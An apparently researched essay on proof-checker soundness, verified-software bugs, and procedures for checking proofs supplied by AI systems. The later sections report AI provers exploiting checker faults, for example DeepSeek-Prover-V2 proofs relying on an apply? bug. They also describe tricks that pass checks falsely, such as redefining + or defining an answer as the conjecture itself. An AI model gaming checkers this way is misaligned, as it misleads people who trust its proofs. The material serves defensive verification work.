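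Many proofs use this. In proof by reflection, a user writes a program that decides a class of questions, proves the program correct once, and then has the kernel run it. Another Hacker News discussion gives Georges Gonthier's work in Coq as an example. Gonthier led the proof of the four colour theorem, which depends on a very large computation.

A commenter who develops the proof assistant Practal disagreed that computation has to be in the kernel. He suggested starting with a simple logic and adding faster procedures only after someone has proved them correct. This design would keep most of the benefit Paulson wants, but it would need much more proof work up front. The commenter thinks that work is now practical because formalisation has become fast. HOL Light's small kernel has already helped one such project, *Candle* (2025), a clone of HOL Light that its developers proved sound down to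 the machine code.

#### How hard anyone has looked

Another objection is that people have found fewer bugs in HOL systems because they have looked less. In a different Hacker News thread, a commenter argued that the number of known bugs depends on how many people use a system and read its source code. His example was Metamath, which is so simple that its checkers do little more than substitute strings of symbols. He had still found soundness bugs in a couple of the major checkers, because so few people had examined them closely.

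This objection is strong against comparing the totals, since the number of bugs found in Rocq and Lean jumped as soon as AI systems searched for them. It is weaker against Paulson's structural argument, because a bug in Isabelle's datatype code should not yield a false theorem as long as the kernel checks each step, however hard someone searches that code.

An attacker may not need a kernel bug. Tjark Weber pointed out on the Isabelle mailing list that an Isabelle file can contain arbitrary ML code, so nobody can trust what Isabelle displays while processing a file from a dishonest author. Paulson agreed and wrote that none of the developers claimed that their software met a security requirement.

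#### Where the faults go instead

HOL systems keep inductive types out of the kernel, but users must still trust the basic definition mechanisms, which a HOL system cannot construct from anything simpler. These mechanisms are much smaller than Lean's code for inductive types, but they have still had faults, including the circular type in Isabelle, the unchecked overloading in Isabelle2005 and the stray type variables in early HOL.

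Code outside the kernel can also produce a definition that is consistent but wrong. For example, it might generate a type that lacks one of the constructors the user asked for. The kernel cannot detect this mistake, so it would accept every step, and later theorems would be about the wrong type. Paulson stressed in 2016 that even consistent definitions can be wrong. Such a mistake is less dangerous than a proof of `False`, since it affects only theorems that use the definition.

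A simpler logic does not guarantee a small kernel either. Makarius estimated in 2015 that Isabelle's critical code was about as large as Coq's, or slightly smaller. Isabelle's kernel includes extra features such as higher-order unification, a complicated procedure for matching expressions that contain unknown functions. HOL Light is therefore a better example of Paulson's ideal than Isabelle, his own system.

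#### What dependent types are for

The Kunčar and Popescu bug points to a drawback of HOL's simplicity. Coq has type classes too, but it implements them by passing the relevant operations as arguments. The type of red-black trees, for instance, would take the ordering as an extra input, so there would be no undefined ≤ for a circular definition to use. This requires a type that depends on a value, which HOL does not allow. Isabelle's developers added overloading to the logic instead, and this made the inconsistency possible. Leaving dependent types out of the logic therefore moved some of the complexity into the definition mechanism.

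Paulson doubts that mathematicians need dependent types very much. In *Why not just use Lean?*, he notes that the main mathematical libraries for both Lean and Rocq discourage using them. He admits that in 2017 he would have been far more cautious about what mathematics Isabelle could handle. He and his colleagues have since learned to avoid the difficulties by no longer "forcing everything to be a type". He advises people to use Lean if their colleagues know it and its libraries contain the results they need. Many users will therefore rely on Lean's larger kernel for reasons that have little to do with its design.

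## Bugs found in verified compilers and other verified software

Verified software has a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. People can also run it and look for behaviour that the proof should have ruled out, a test that pure mathematics does not allow. Researchers have tested a C compiler, three distributed systems and a compression library this way. They found many bugs, but traced none of the programs' misbehaviour to a proof assistant accepting a false proof.

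### What CompCert's theorem covers

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. A miscompilation occurs when those instructions behave differently from the source program. CompCert, a C compiler for critical software, is written mostly in Coq and has a proof that rules out miscompilation within certain limits.

The CompCert manual calls the central result the semantic preservation theorem. The theorem states that if the compiler produces code from a source program, the code's observable behavior matches or improves on one of the behaviors allowed for the source program.

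Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, its accesses to volatile variables (memory that hardware devices may also use), and whether and how it ends. It does not include running time or memory use. The words "improve on" allow for undefined behaviour. If the source program makes a mistake to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array, the compiled program may do anything. The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so a crash during compilation does not contradict the proof.

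CompCert's proof has 15 parts, one for each pass of the compiler, and each part covers every possible input program. Some algorithms inside the passes are not themselves proved correct. For example, the register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, is ordinary OCaml code, and proved code can check its output. The table shows where the proof begins and ends.

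| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program inserts included files and expands macros | No |
| Parsing | CompCert turns the text into a syntax tree | Mostly, but not in early versions |
| Elaboration | CompCert adds types and simplifies the tree | No, apart from a final type check |
| 15 compilation passes | CompCert optimises the program and translates it into abstract assembly code | Yes |
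| Assembly output | CompCert expands some instructions into several and prints the result as text | No |
| Assembling and linking | External programs produce machine code and join separate files together | No |

According to the CompCert manual, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. The theorem also relies on a formal definition of C and a model of each processor. Only reading and testing can show whether these match the C standard and the real chips. Coq's extractor translates CompCert into OCaml to run it, so the extractor and the OCaml compiler are also part of the trusted base.

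Two verified tools can also fail to provide a combined guarantee if their proofs define a shared language differently. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a correctness proof in Isabelle. Monniaux and Boulmé quote its lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who argues against using CompCert to extend that proof to the machine code because nobody can be certain that seL4's proof and CompCert's use the same semantics for C. He considers it safer to compile with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and then verify that its output matches the source.

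### Testing eleven C compilers with random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known test of CompCert. The team spent three years testing 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. Five of the compilers were commercial, and the others included GCC, LLVM and CompCert.

Each random program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compile it with several compilers, run the executables and compare the checksums, so nobody needs to know what the program should do. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

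This works only if the program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. Csmith has to avoid depending on any of them, which it does in several ways:

- It never generates some risky constructions, such as recursive functions, and it gives every variable a starting value.
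- It tracks where each pointer may point and which variables each piece of code reads and writes. If a new piece would conflict with code in the same expression, Csmith discards it and tries another.
- When it completes a loop, it repeats the analysis, because a statement near the end can make an earlier one unsafe on the next round. It then deletes code from the end of the loop until the whole program is safe.
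- It builds checks into the program itself, for example to prevent arithmetic overflow and keep array positions within bounds.

About 10% of the programs appeared to run forever, so the researchers used time limits.

Every compiler that Yang and colleagues tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, although their method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared.

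Many of the bugs were in the middle end, the part of a compiler that optimises code independently of the source language and the processor. It accounted for 49 of the 79 GCC bugs and 75 of the 202 in LLVM. The most common cause was a faulty safety check, the test that decides whether an optimisation is valid for a particular piece of code. LLVM had a bug of this kind in the treatment of conditions like these:

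```
x == -5 || x < -3      can become      x < -3
x == 0  || x < -3      must stay as it is
```

In the first line, the test for -5 is redundant because -5 is less than -3. LLVM should have checked that the constant in the left-hand test was smaller than the one on the right, but it compared them as unsigned numbers, which turns -3 into a number above four billion. It therefore treated 0 as smaller than -3 and dropped the test for 0. A developer adding this optimisation to CompCert would have to prove that the old and new conditions always agree, and the proof would fail at x = 0.

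CompCert had bugs too. The first miscompilation that the researchers found involved this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC miscompiled a function that returns the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. C treats `1 && x` as a signed integer equal to 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1, but the compiled code returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, before the proved passes begin. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to C's rules for converting between integer types.

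Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. A function starts by reserving memory with an instruction that has only 16 bits for the amount. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert could output an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes, which doesn't fit. The assembler rejected these instructions, so no faulty program resulted. The researchers also found a handful of crashes in CompCert.

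Yang and colleagues found no middle-end bugs in CompCert, although they found some in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after testing CompCert for about six years of processor time, they could no longer make its development version miscompile anything. This is strong evidence that the proved passes are correct, because Csmith was designed mainly to find middle-end bugs. The evidence covers only part of C, however, because Csmith did not yet generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation.

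### Bugs found in CompCert since 2011

Monniaux and Boulmé examined the bugs found by 2022 in CompCert and two modified versions of it. None was in the proved parts. Most were in the last step, where unproved OCaml code expands and prints instructions.

Some of these bugs were simple slips. CompCert printed the arguments of certain multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order, and CompCert-KVX, a version for another processor, printed "and" instead of "nand". Such mistakes survive because the instructions are rare. The CompCert-KVX developers found the "nand" bug by compiling random programs. A more serious bug affected the code for copying a block of memory on four processor families. The code checked incorrectly whether two of its registers were the same, so CompCert could silently produce a faulty program.

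The front end also had a few faults. One occurred when a program with a global three-byte array `t` declared, on a single line, a local four-byte array `t` and an array `s` of the same size as `t`. The C standard requires `s` to have four bytes, but CompCert used the global `t` and gave `s` three.

Other mistakes were in the processor models and had no effect on compiled programs. Some instructions overwrite registers that they use for intermediate results. The models for three processor families omitted some of these registers, which seems to have been harmless only because CompCert never kept anything important in them. An optimisation that did so could have been proved correct and still produced faulty programs. Release notes from AbsInt, which sells CompCert, describe similar cases. *CompCert 3.5* (2019) reports corrections to how the models treated one PowerPC register and one x86 status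 flag. The generated code had been right, but "was proved correct against the wrong specification". Testing compiled programs cannot reveal such an error, because the programs run correctly.

Verified compilers have repeatedly produced code that exceeds the numeric limits of processor instructions. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017) includes a fix for an overflow in ARM code with large stack frames, much like the PowerPC bug that Yang and colleagues had found, and *CompCert Release 18.10* (2018) includes one for jumps too long for 64-bit PowerPC processors. CakeML, a verified compiler for the language ML, had a similar problem on MIPS processors. Monniaux and Boulmé take this as a sign that developers easily forget such limits, and they warn that the assembler may not always catch the mistake.

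Bugs have also turned up in parts of C that Csmith did not cover in 2011. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.3* (2018) lists a bug that produced wrong code for unions with several bit-fields, which are variables only a few bits wide. CompCert handled bit-fields in an unproved step at the time, but its developers have since moved this work into the proved part. The front end remains a source of errors. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* (February 2026) lists corrections to how the compiler converts values in `switch` statements and to minor errors in compile-time calculations.

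Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by the extractor or by the axioms that connect the Coq code to OCaml functions. They observe that academics pay a lot of attention to eliminating both, whereas most of the actual bugs call for ordinary testing of printing code and processor models. The recorded bugs support this, though extractor bugs might also be harder to notice.

CompCert's history is also reassuring about Coq, because nobody seems to have traced an error in the compiler to any of Coq's critical bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé argue that this is unsurprising, since a developer would have to trigger a Coq bug by accident, fail to notice it, and use it to verify an optimisation whose errors are too rare for tests to catch. Like the risk estimates in Coq's bug list, this argument assumes that developers are honest.

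Nobody seems to have searched CompCert for bugs with AI as extensively as Rocq and Lean, so the small number of bugs found in it recently may be partly due to less searching.

### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers cooperate over a network, often keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. The rules they follow to stay consistent, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Verdi and Chapar use Coq, and IronFleet uses Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier.

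The researchers read the code, wrote tests and simulated faults in networks and file systems. They found 16 bugs:

| Cause | Bugs | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network returns a whole request | The server could crash |
| Disk operations | 3 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one | A crash at the wrong moment lost data |
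| Resource limits | 3 | Verdi's developers assumed that a network packet can have any size | A recovering server could stop a healthy one from answering clients |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice | A faulty server could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked crashes of the prover | Any program could pass verification |

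The 11 bugs in the first three rows affected running servers, and nine of them could make a server crash or hang. They arose mostly in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. This layer is usually only a few hundred lines long, but the proofs depend on assumptions about how it behaves.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that the server no longer recognised and ignored duplicated requests. The altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this and did not regard it as a bug, because they interpreted the property they had proved differently. They added a comment to the code to clarify their interpretation. The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar, where verifying a test proved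 nothing because the test only repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it and so could never fail.

The fault in IronFleet's build tool was the most dangerous for anyone relying on the proofs. The tool read Dafny's report only as far as the line with the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that number was zero and the crash message appeared further down. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet crashed because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, so the tool approved every program, including one that asserted a contradiction. As with the Isabelle release that accepted unfinished proofs, the fault was in a tool that runs the checker, not in the checker's logic.

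Fonseca and colleagues excluded the core of each verifier from their study, so the absence of bugs there is not evidence that Coq or Dafny is sound. It is more meaningful that they looked specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none.

For comparison, the study also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. It warns against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, since the unverified ones are much larger and have many more features. Of the 555 bugs in the unverified systems, 12 (about 2%) were in the protocols, while data storage and management tools accounted for 70%. The proofs therefore seem to have eliminated a type of bug that is hard to avoid but fairly rare. Verifying storage and management code would probably prevent more failures.

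### A compression library written and proved by AI

The lean-zip library is a more recent example. Ten AI agents wrote this Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. As of April 2026, its main theorem was that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. In June, slides from the Lean (2026) project gave a newer version of the theorem that replaces the fixed limit with a maximum size chosen by the caller.

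Two functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip's other proofs, which concern the compression format itself, are also important. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker would send the decompressor a file made some other way.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of lean-zip over a weekend in April. The tester removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 files based on past vulnerabilities in zlib. It found two bugs in more than 105 million runs.

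One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and the code reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Lean-zip had no theorems about this part.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which calculates the size of a new array by adding 24 bytes to the space requested. The runtime didn't check whether the sum fit into 64 bits. For an enormous request, the sum wrapped around to about 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data into the array than the array had room for. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it also affected programs unrelated to lean-zip.

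The agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. This is good news for the library's users but limited evidence for the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory faults in any program written in it, with or without a correctness proof. The tools mainly detected crashes and memory faults, so they might have missed cases where the library silently decompressed a file to the wrong data, which is the type of error that the main theorem excludes.

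John Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, compared the result to his own experience with CompCert. Someone replied that the missing theorem about archives was not a failure of verification, since the developers had never stated what that code should do. This is a fair distinction, but the code can still crash a user's server.

### Where the verified code ends

People who call software verified do not always mean the same parts of it. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which describes five vulnerabilities in libcrux, hpke-rs and libcrux-psq, three cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Both could be right if the bugs were in parts of the libraries that have no proofs. Users install the whole library, though, so a vulnerability matters to them even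 if it is in unverified code. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, and it also accuses CE Labs of blocking its account and rejecting working fixes.

The claim that verified code has no bugs is also somewhat circular. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the code cannot violate the theorem. Any bug must then involve unproved code, a false assumption or a property that the theorem leaves out, so people can always say afterwards that it was outside the verified part. These studies add that no proof turned out to be invalid, and that the unproved parts caused failures even when they were small.

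Two bugs are harder to dismiss in this way because they were in proved code. One was in Verdi. When a server recovers after a long absence, the leading server uses a function to list the requests it missed. This function came directly from proved Coq code, and nobody has suggested that it would produce the wrong list. But it calls itself once for each missed request, and each call uses stack space. If the recovering server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. The recovering server could then crash each new leader in the same way until the whole system was down.

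The proof did not cover memory use, and neither does CompCert's theorem. Fonseca and colleagues thought this bug would be difficult to fix, because the developers would have to reason about memory throughout the verified code. Their testing tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but not this one.

The other case is from CompCert 2.4, where one of the proved optimisations gave a wrong result for a program split across two files. The first file sets a variable x to 1, writes 0 through a pointer and prints x + x. The second file makes the pointer refer to x, so the program should print 0. The compiled program printed 2 because CompCert's analysis of read-only memory was wrong for programs that combine separately compiled files.

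The proof was valid, but at that time it applied only to programs that CompCert compiles as a single unit. Most large C programs consist of many files, so the theorem did not cover the way people normally use a compiler. The software group at Seoul National University found this bug and one other while working on a proof for separately compiled files. CompCert's theorem has covered such programs since version 2.7.

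## Checking a proof that an AI has delivered

CompCert's users had to find out exactly which programs its theorem covered. Someone who receives a proof from an AI must likewise find out what it proves, and must also consider that it may exploit a bug in the checker. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and unreviewed AI proofs count as malicious.

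This is a sensible default even for an AI with no wish to deceive, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever the checker accepts. Before version 4.20.0, Lean's `apply?` tactic, which searches for a theorem that fits the current goal, could report success even though the kernel had never checked the result. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model for writing Lean proofs, relied on this bug. A model rewarded for such a trick during training is likely to use it again.

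### Why a clean build and a clean axiom list are not enough

*PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) warned that a metaprogram can add a "theorem" to Lean's table of accepted declarations without sending it to the kernel. Lean treats everything in the table as already checked by the kernel, so later proofs can use the fake theorem, and `#print axioms` reports no axioms for those proofs. Carneiro replied that he did not consider this a soundness bug, since it bypasses the checking. He suggested thinking of a proof assistant as a compiler that produces proofs, and leaving the checking to a small, separate program. Within a day, another user had a prototype that sent every stored declaration through the kernel, as lean4checker now does.

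Replaying a proof does not help if the theorem does not mean what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that redefines `+` on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves `1 + 0 = 0`. The proof is valid, because 1 times 0 is 0. It passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom check, and Lean still displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

In the 2023 discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard argued that such tricks are easy to spot because the statement of a theorem is usually short. Eric Wieser answered that the redefinition could be anywhere in the million lines of code that come with the statement. Wieser's point matters more for AI proofs, since few people will read those lines.

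According to Rute, lean4checker would not have caught the DeepSeek proofs either, because it does not check that the theorem exists in the compiled file. He proposed an official tool to compare a submitted proof with a trusted statement. Two unofficial ones already existed, SafeVerify and Rob Lewis's autograder for students' homework. Lean's developers later built comparator, originally for a series of mathematics competitions for AI. According to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, the autograder now uses comparator to confirm its verdicts. The public leaderboard described in lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* does too.

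Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest that comparator does not address the `apply?` fault. This seems mistaken, since comparator accepts a theorem only if it appears in the exported file and the kernel accepts its proof there.

### Seven steps for a Lean proof

| Step | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the statement and its definitions independently of the AI | A theorem that the AI has weakened or changed | The recipient's own mistakes |
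| 2. Build the AI's files in a sandbox | Failed proofs; code that deletes files or alters the trusted statement | A `sorry` in an imported file; theorems added without the kernel |
| 3. List the axioms | `sorry` anywhere in the proof; added axioms; native computation | Changed definitions; theorems added without the kernel; a metaprogram that changes what the command prints |
| 4. Export the proof | Metaprograms that interfere with the kernel's memory | Malformed declarations, which survive the export |
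| 5. Compare the export with the trusted statement | Changed definitions or notation; a missing theorem | A trusted statement that is itself wrong |
| 6. Replay the export in the official kernel and in current external checkers | Theorems added without the kernel; malformed declarations that at least one checker rejects | A fault that all the checkers share; separate faults that one proof exploits together |
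| 7. Record all versions | Nothing immediately, but the record later shows which bugs could have affected the check | |

The command `lake comparator --paranoid` carries out steps 2 to 6, using all the kernels that come with Lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs the same kernels but does not compare the proof with a trusted statement, so it would accept the theorem about `1 + 0`.

Building the project and listing its axioms by hand is still worthwhile because it quickly exposes an unfinished proof. The recipient should do this on a different machine from the one that will run comparator. Comparator's guarantee assumes that nobody has already compiled the AI's files on the machine where it runs, since a metaprogram in them could have altered the trusted statement.

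Compiling a proof can also be difficult. The Xena post's author declined to make any claims about Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until Anthropic provided a machine large enough to compile it.

### Getting the statement right

No checker can do the first step, and mistakes in it are common even in published collections of problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections used to test AI provers in Lean: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran automated checks on 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. For 398 of these findings, the checks produced a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong.

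These numbers are not an error rate, because the 13 versions overlap and most findings are only warnings, such as that a problem divides by something the check could not show to be nonzero. Half of the certified findings (199) concern axioms in ProverBench, which are dangerous because a prover can "solve" a problem by citing an axiom in its file. In another 79 cases, the checks found specific values for which the statement is false.

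Many of the warnings come from Lean's arithmetic, which gives every operation an answer. For natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and the real square root of −1 is also 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this to build a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes:

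1. The real conjecture asks for primes p and q with p + q = n.
2. The misleading version asks, in effect, for primes with p + q − n = 0.
3. If n is 20, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this, because 6 − 20 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers.
4. The same two primes work for every even n from 6 upwards, so the statement is easy to prove.

The proof used no extra axioms, and all six kernel checks in an online version of comparator accepted it. The formal statement is true, so this result was correct.

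A statement can also be wrong because nothing satisfies its assumptions. An early version of one CombiBench problem assumed a sequence with period N and no smaller period. Under the formal definition, 0 counted as a period of every sequence, so no sequence met the condition and the theorem followed trivially.

A sound kernel rejects any proof of a false statement, so false statements matter less here than true ones with the wrong meaning. *Ground False*, another audit of formal benchmarks, examined 367 ProofNet statements and found 104 that were false and another 100 that were not false but did not match the original problem. Those 100, over a quarter of the total, could have misled someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof. The automated checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues had certified only five defects in the original ProofNet and one in a corrected version, so passing such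 checks is weak evidence that a statement is right.

Several cheap tests help before anyone starts looking for a proof:

- **Try small cases.** Evaluating the misleading Goldbach statement at n = 20 reveals the mistake.
- **Find an example that satisfies the assumptions.** This rules out a theorem that is true only because it applies to nothing.
- **Turn off Lean's `autoImplicit` option.** When it is on, Lean can treat a mistyped name as a new variable instead of reporting an error.
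- **Ask a language model to look for mismatches.** In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It can help a person decide where to look but cannot replace the person.

A surprisingly easy proof is another warning sign. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, solved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

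Writing the statement independently is not always practical. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, according to Xena. If an AI wrote those definitions, someone has to read them before using them in a trusted statement, because comparator would not check whether they are correct.

#### When the formal proof comes with a paper

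The recipient should also compare the formal statement with the paper's main theorem. In one paper from the October release, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The accompanying Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Xena considers impressive but which is not the full conjecture. In a smaller example, the website Artificial Wasteland checked 26 of its own Lean files. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that all six kernels accepted every file, but that 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

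Even if the formal statement matches the written one, the proofs may differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can change the argument wherever the original does not work. This is no reason to doubt a theorem whose formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written proof's method has to check that proof separately.

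Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. Because this result is about all possible texts, it does not prevent a person from checking one particular statement.

### How comparator checks the proof

The recipient writes a challenge file, which contains the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The AI supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, describes what happens next:

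1. Comparator builds the challenge file in a sandbox and exports the result as text.
2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It compares the theorem's statement in the two exports, together with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms that the recipient has allowed, normally the three standard ones.
5. It passes the exported solution to the official kernel and to any other kernels that the recipient has selected.

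The third step catches the redefined `+`, because the symbol means addition in the challenge and multiplication in the solution. The AI can add its own lemmas, definitions and tactics as long as they do not change the statement.

Exporting to text also avoids a weakness of lean4checker, which reads Lean's compiled files without checking that their format is valid. Lean loads these files straight into memory, so an attacker could craft one that corrupts the program reading it.

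Comparator still relies on its own code and on the sandbox. As of July 2026, its instructions include an extra setting to guard against a known vulnerability in landrun, the sandbox program. Comparator also runs the official kernel in its own process, outside the sandbox. The developers consider this safe because at worst the kernel would accept a bad proof, which could also happen in a separate process. That may be slightly optimistic, because the overflow in Lean's memory management shows that a proof can corrupt memory, and attackers have often used memory corruption in other software to run their own code. Running the whole procedure on a disposable machine limits the damage.

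Some challenges ask the AI to supply a definition as well as a proof, and these are easy to cheat. Suppose a recipient wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The challenge asks for a statement called `Answer` and a proof that `Answer` is equivalent to the hypothesis, in the hope that the AI will fill in "true" or "false". The AI can instead define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof of equivalence trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its developers say that something or someone else must always check such definitions. For yes-or-no questions, it is safer to write one challenge for the conjecture and another for its negation, and see which one the AI proves.

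De Moura writes that the current method for running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on checkers that can re-check only what has changed. Until these are ready, recipients of very large proofs may have to rely on the official kernel alone.

Checking time also affects how people train AI provers. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, noted that replaying an entire project suits important results but is too slow for a training loop. Developers may therefore train models against weaker checks than recipients should use, and the models may learn tricks that only the stronger checks would catch.

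### Recording the versions

An "accepted" result means little later if nobody knows which programs accepted the proof. The recipient should record the exact versions of Lean, Mathlib, the exporter, comparator, the sandbox and every kernel, and store the challenge file, the solution and the exported proof with that record. One benchmark on Reservoir already fixes the source code versions of the sandbox, the exporter and comparator.

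Axiom lists also depend on the proof assistant's version. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers whose axiom list under Lean 4.35.0 contains `propext` and `Quot.sound`. Under Lean 4.36.0, the same file's list also contains `Classical.choice`, because the newer version produces a different proof of a small fact that the theorem uses. The change is harmless, since all three are standard axioms, but someone comparing the lists without the version numbers might suspect tampering.

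### The equivalent steps in Rocq

Rocq does not seem to have a standard counterpart to comparator, but the recipient can get a similar comparison from Rocq itself:

1. Write the statement as a definition in a separate file, and compile it before loading anything from the AI.
2. Compile the AI's files in a sandbox. Reject files that load their own plug-ins, because a plug-in is OCaml code that runs inside Rocq.
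3. Write a short final file that proves the trusted statement by citing the AI's theorem. If the AI has changed a definition in a way that matters, the two statements will not match and Rocq will reject the file.
4. Run `Print Assumptions` on the final theorem. It lists axioms, unfinished proofs and unsafe settings such as disabled universe checking.
5. Run coqchk on all the compiled files, with the option that prints a summary of axioms and unsafe settings.

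The last step is necessary because `Print Assumptions` runs in the same process as any code that the AI's files have loaded, and because bugs in the command have kept it from reporting unsafe settings. The separate program coqchk loads no plug-ins, but it lacks Rocq's two fast evaluators, so a proof with heavy computation can be very slow to check.

Because coqchk shares much of its code with the Rocq kernel, it offers less protection than an external checker written from scratch. A fault in the guard checker may well affect both. Rocq users therefore have more reason than Lean users to keep up with new releases and to look closely at any complicated recursive definitions in an AI's proof.

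### The equivalent steps in Isabelle

In Isabelle, an oracle is code that can declare a theorem without deriving it from the kernel's rules. Isabelle attaches the oracle's name to the theorem and to everything proved from it, and the command `thm_oracles` lists the names attached to a given theorem. The list includes `skip_proof` if the proof relies on the placeholder `sorry`, and it also has an entry for any result that Isabelle obtained by running generated ML code.

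The list does not include axioms, so the recipient also has to search the files for commands that add them, mainly `axiomatization`. Searching for embedded ML code is equally important, because such code can do anything the Isabelle process can do. The simplest policy is to reject all of it, which should rarely be a problem, since most ordinary proofs do not need it. As in Rocq, the recipient can write the statement in a separate file and prove it by citing the AI's theorem. The final check should be a complete build from the command line in a sandbox, using a version other than Isabelle2025-1, which accepted `sorry` by default.

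All this happens inside one program. For an independent check, Isabelle can record proof terms, which are complete proofs that it can export to another checker. It does not do this by default because proof terms take a lot of time and memory, so recording them is most practical for smaller projects. An exported proof term shows where the proof relies on an axiom or oracle but contains no proof of those parts.

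### When someone announces a checker bug

The announcement should help the recipient decide which stored proofs to recheck. It usually gives the affected versions, and for Lean it may also indicate whether the bug survives export. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" survived export, so proofs that comparator accepted before the repair are worth rechecking, especially if an AI wrote them and no up-to-date external checker has accepted them.

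The first step is to upgrade both the proof assistant and the external checkers. After the Collatz bug, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) recommended the latest version of the external checker nanoda as well as the repaired Lean.

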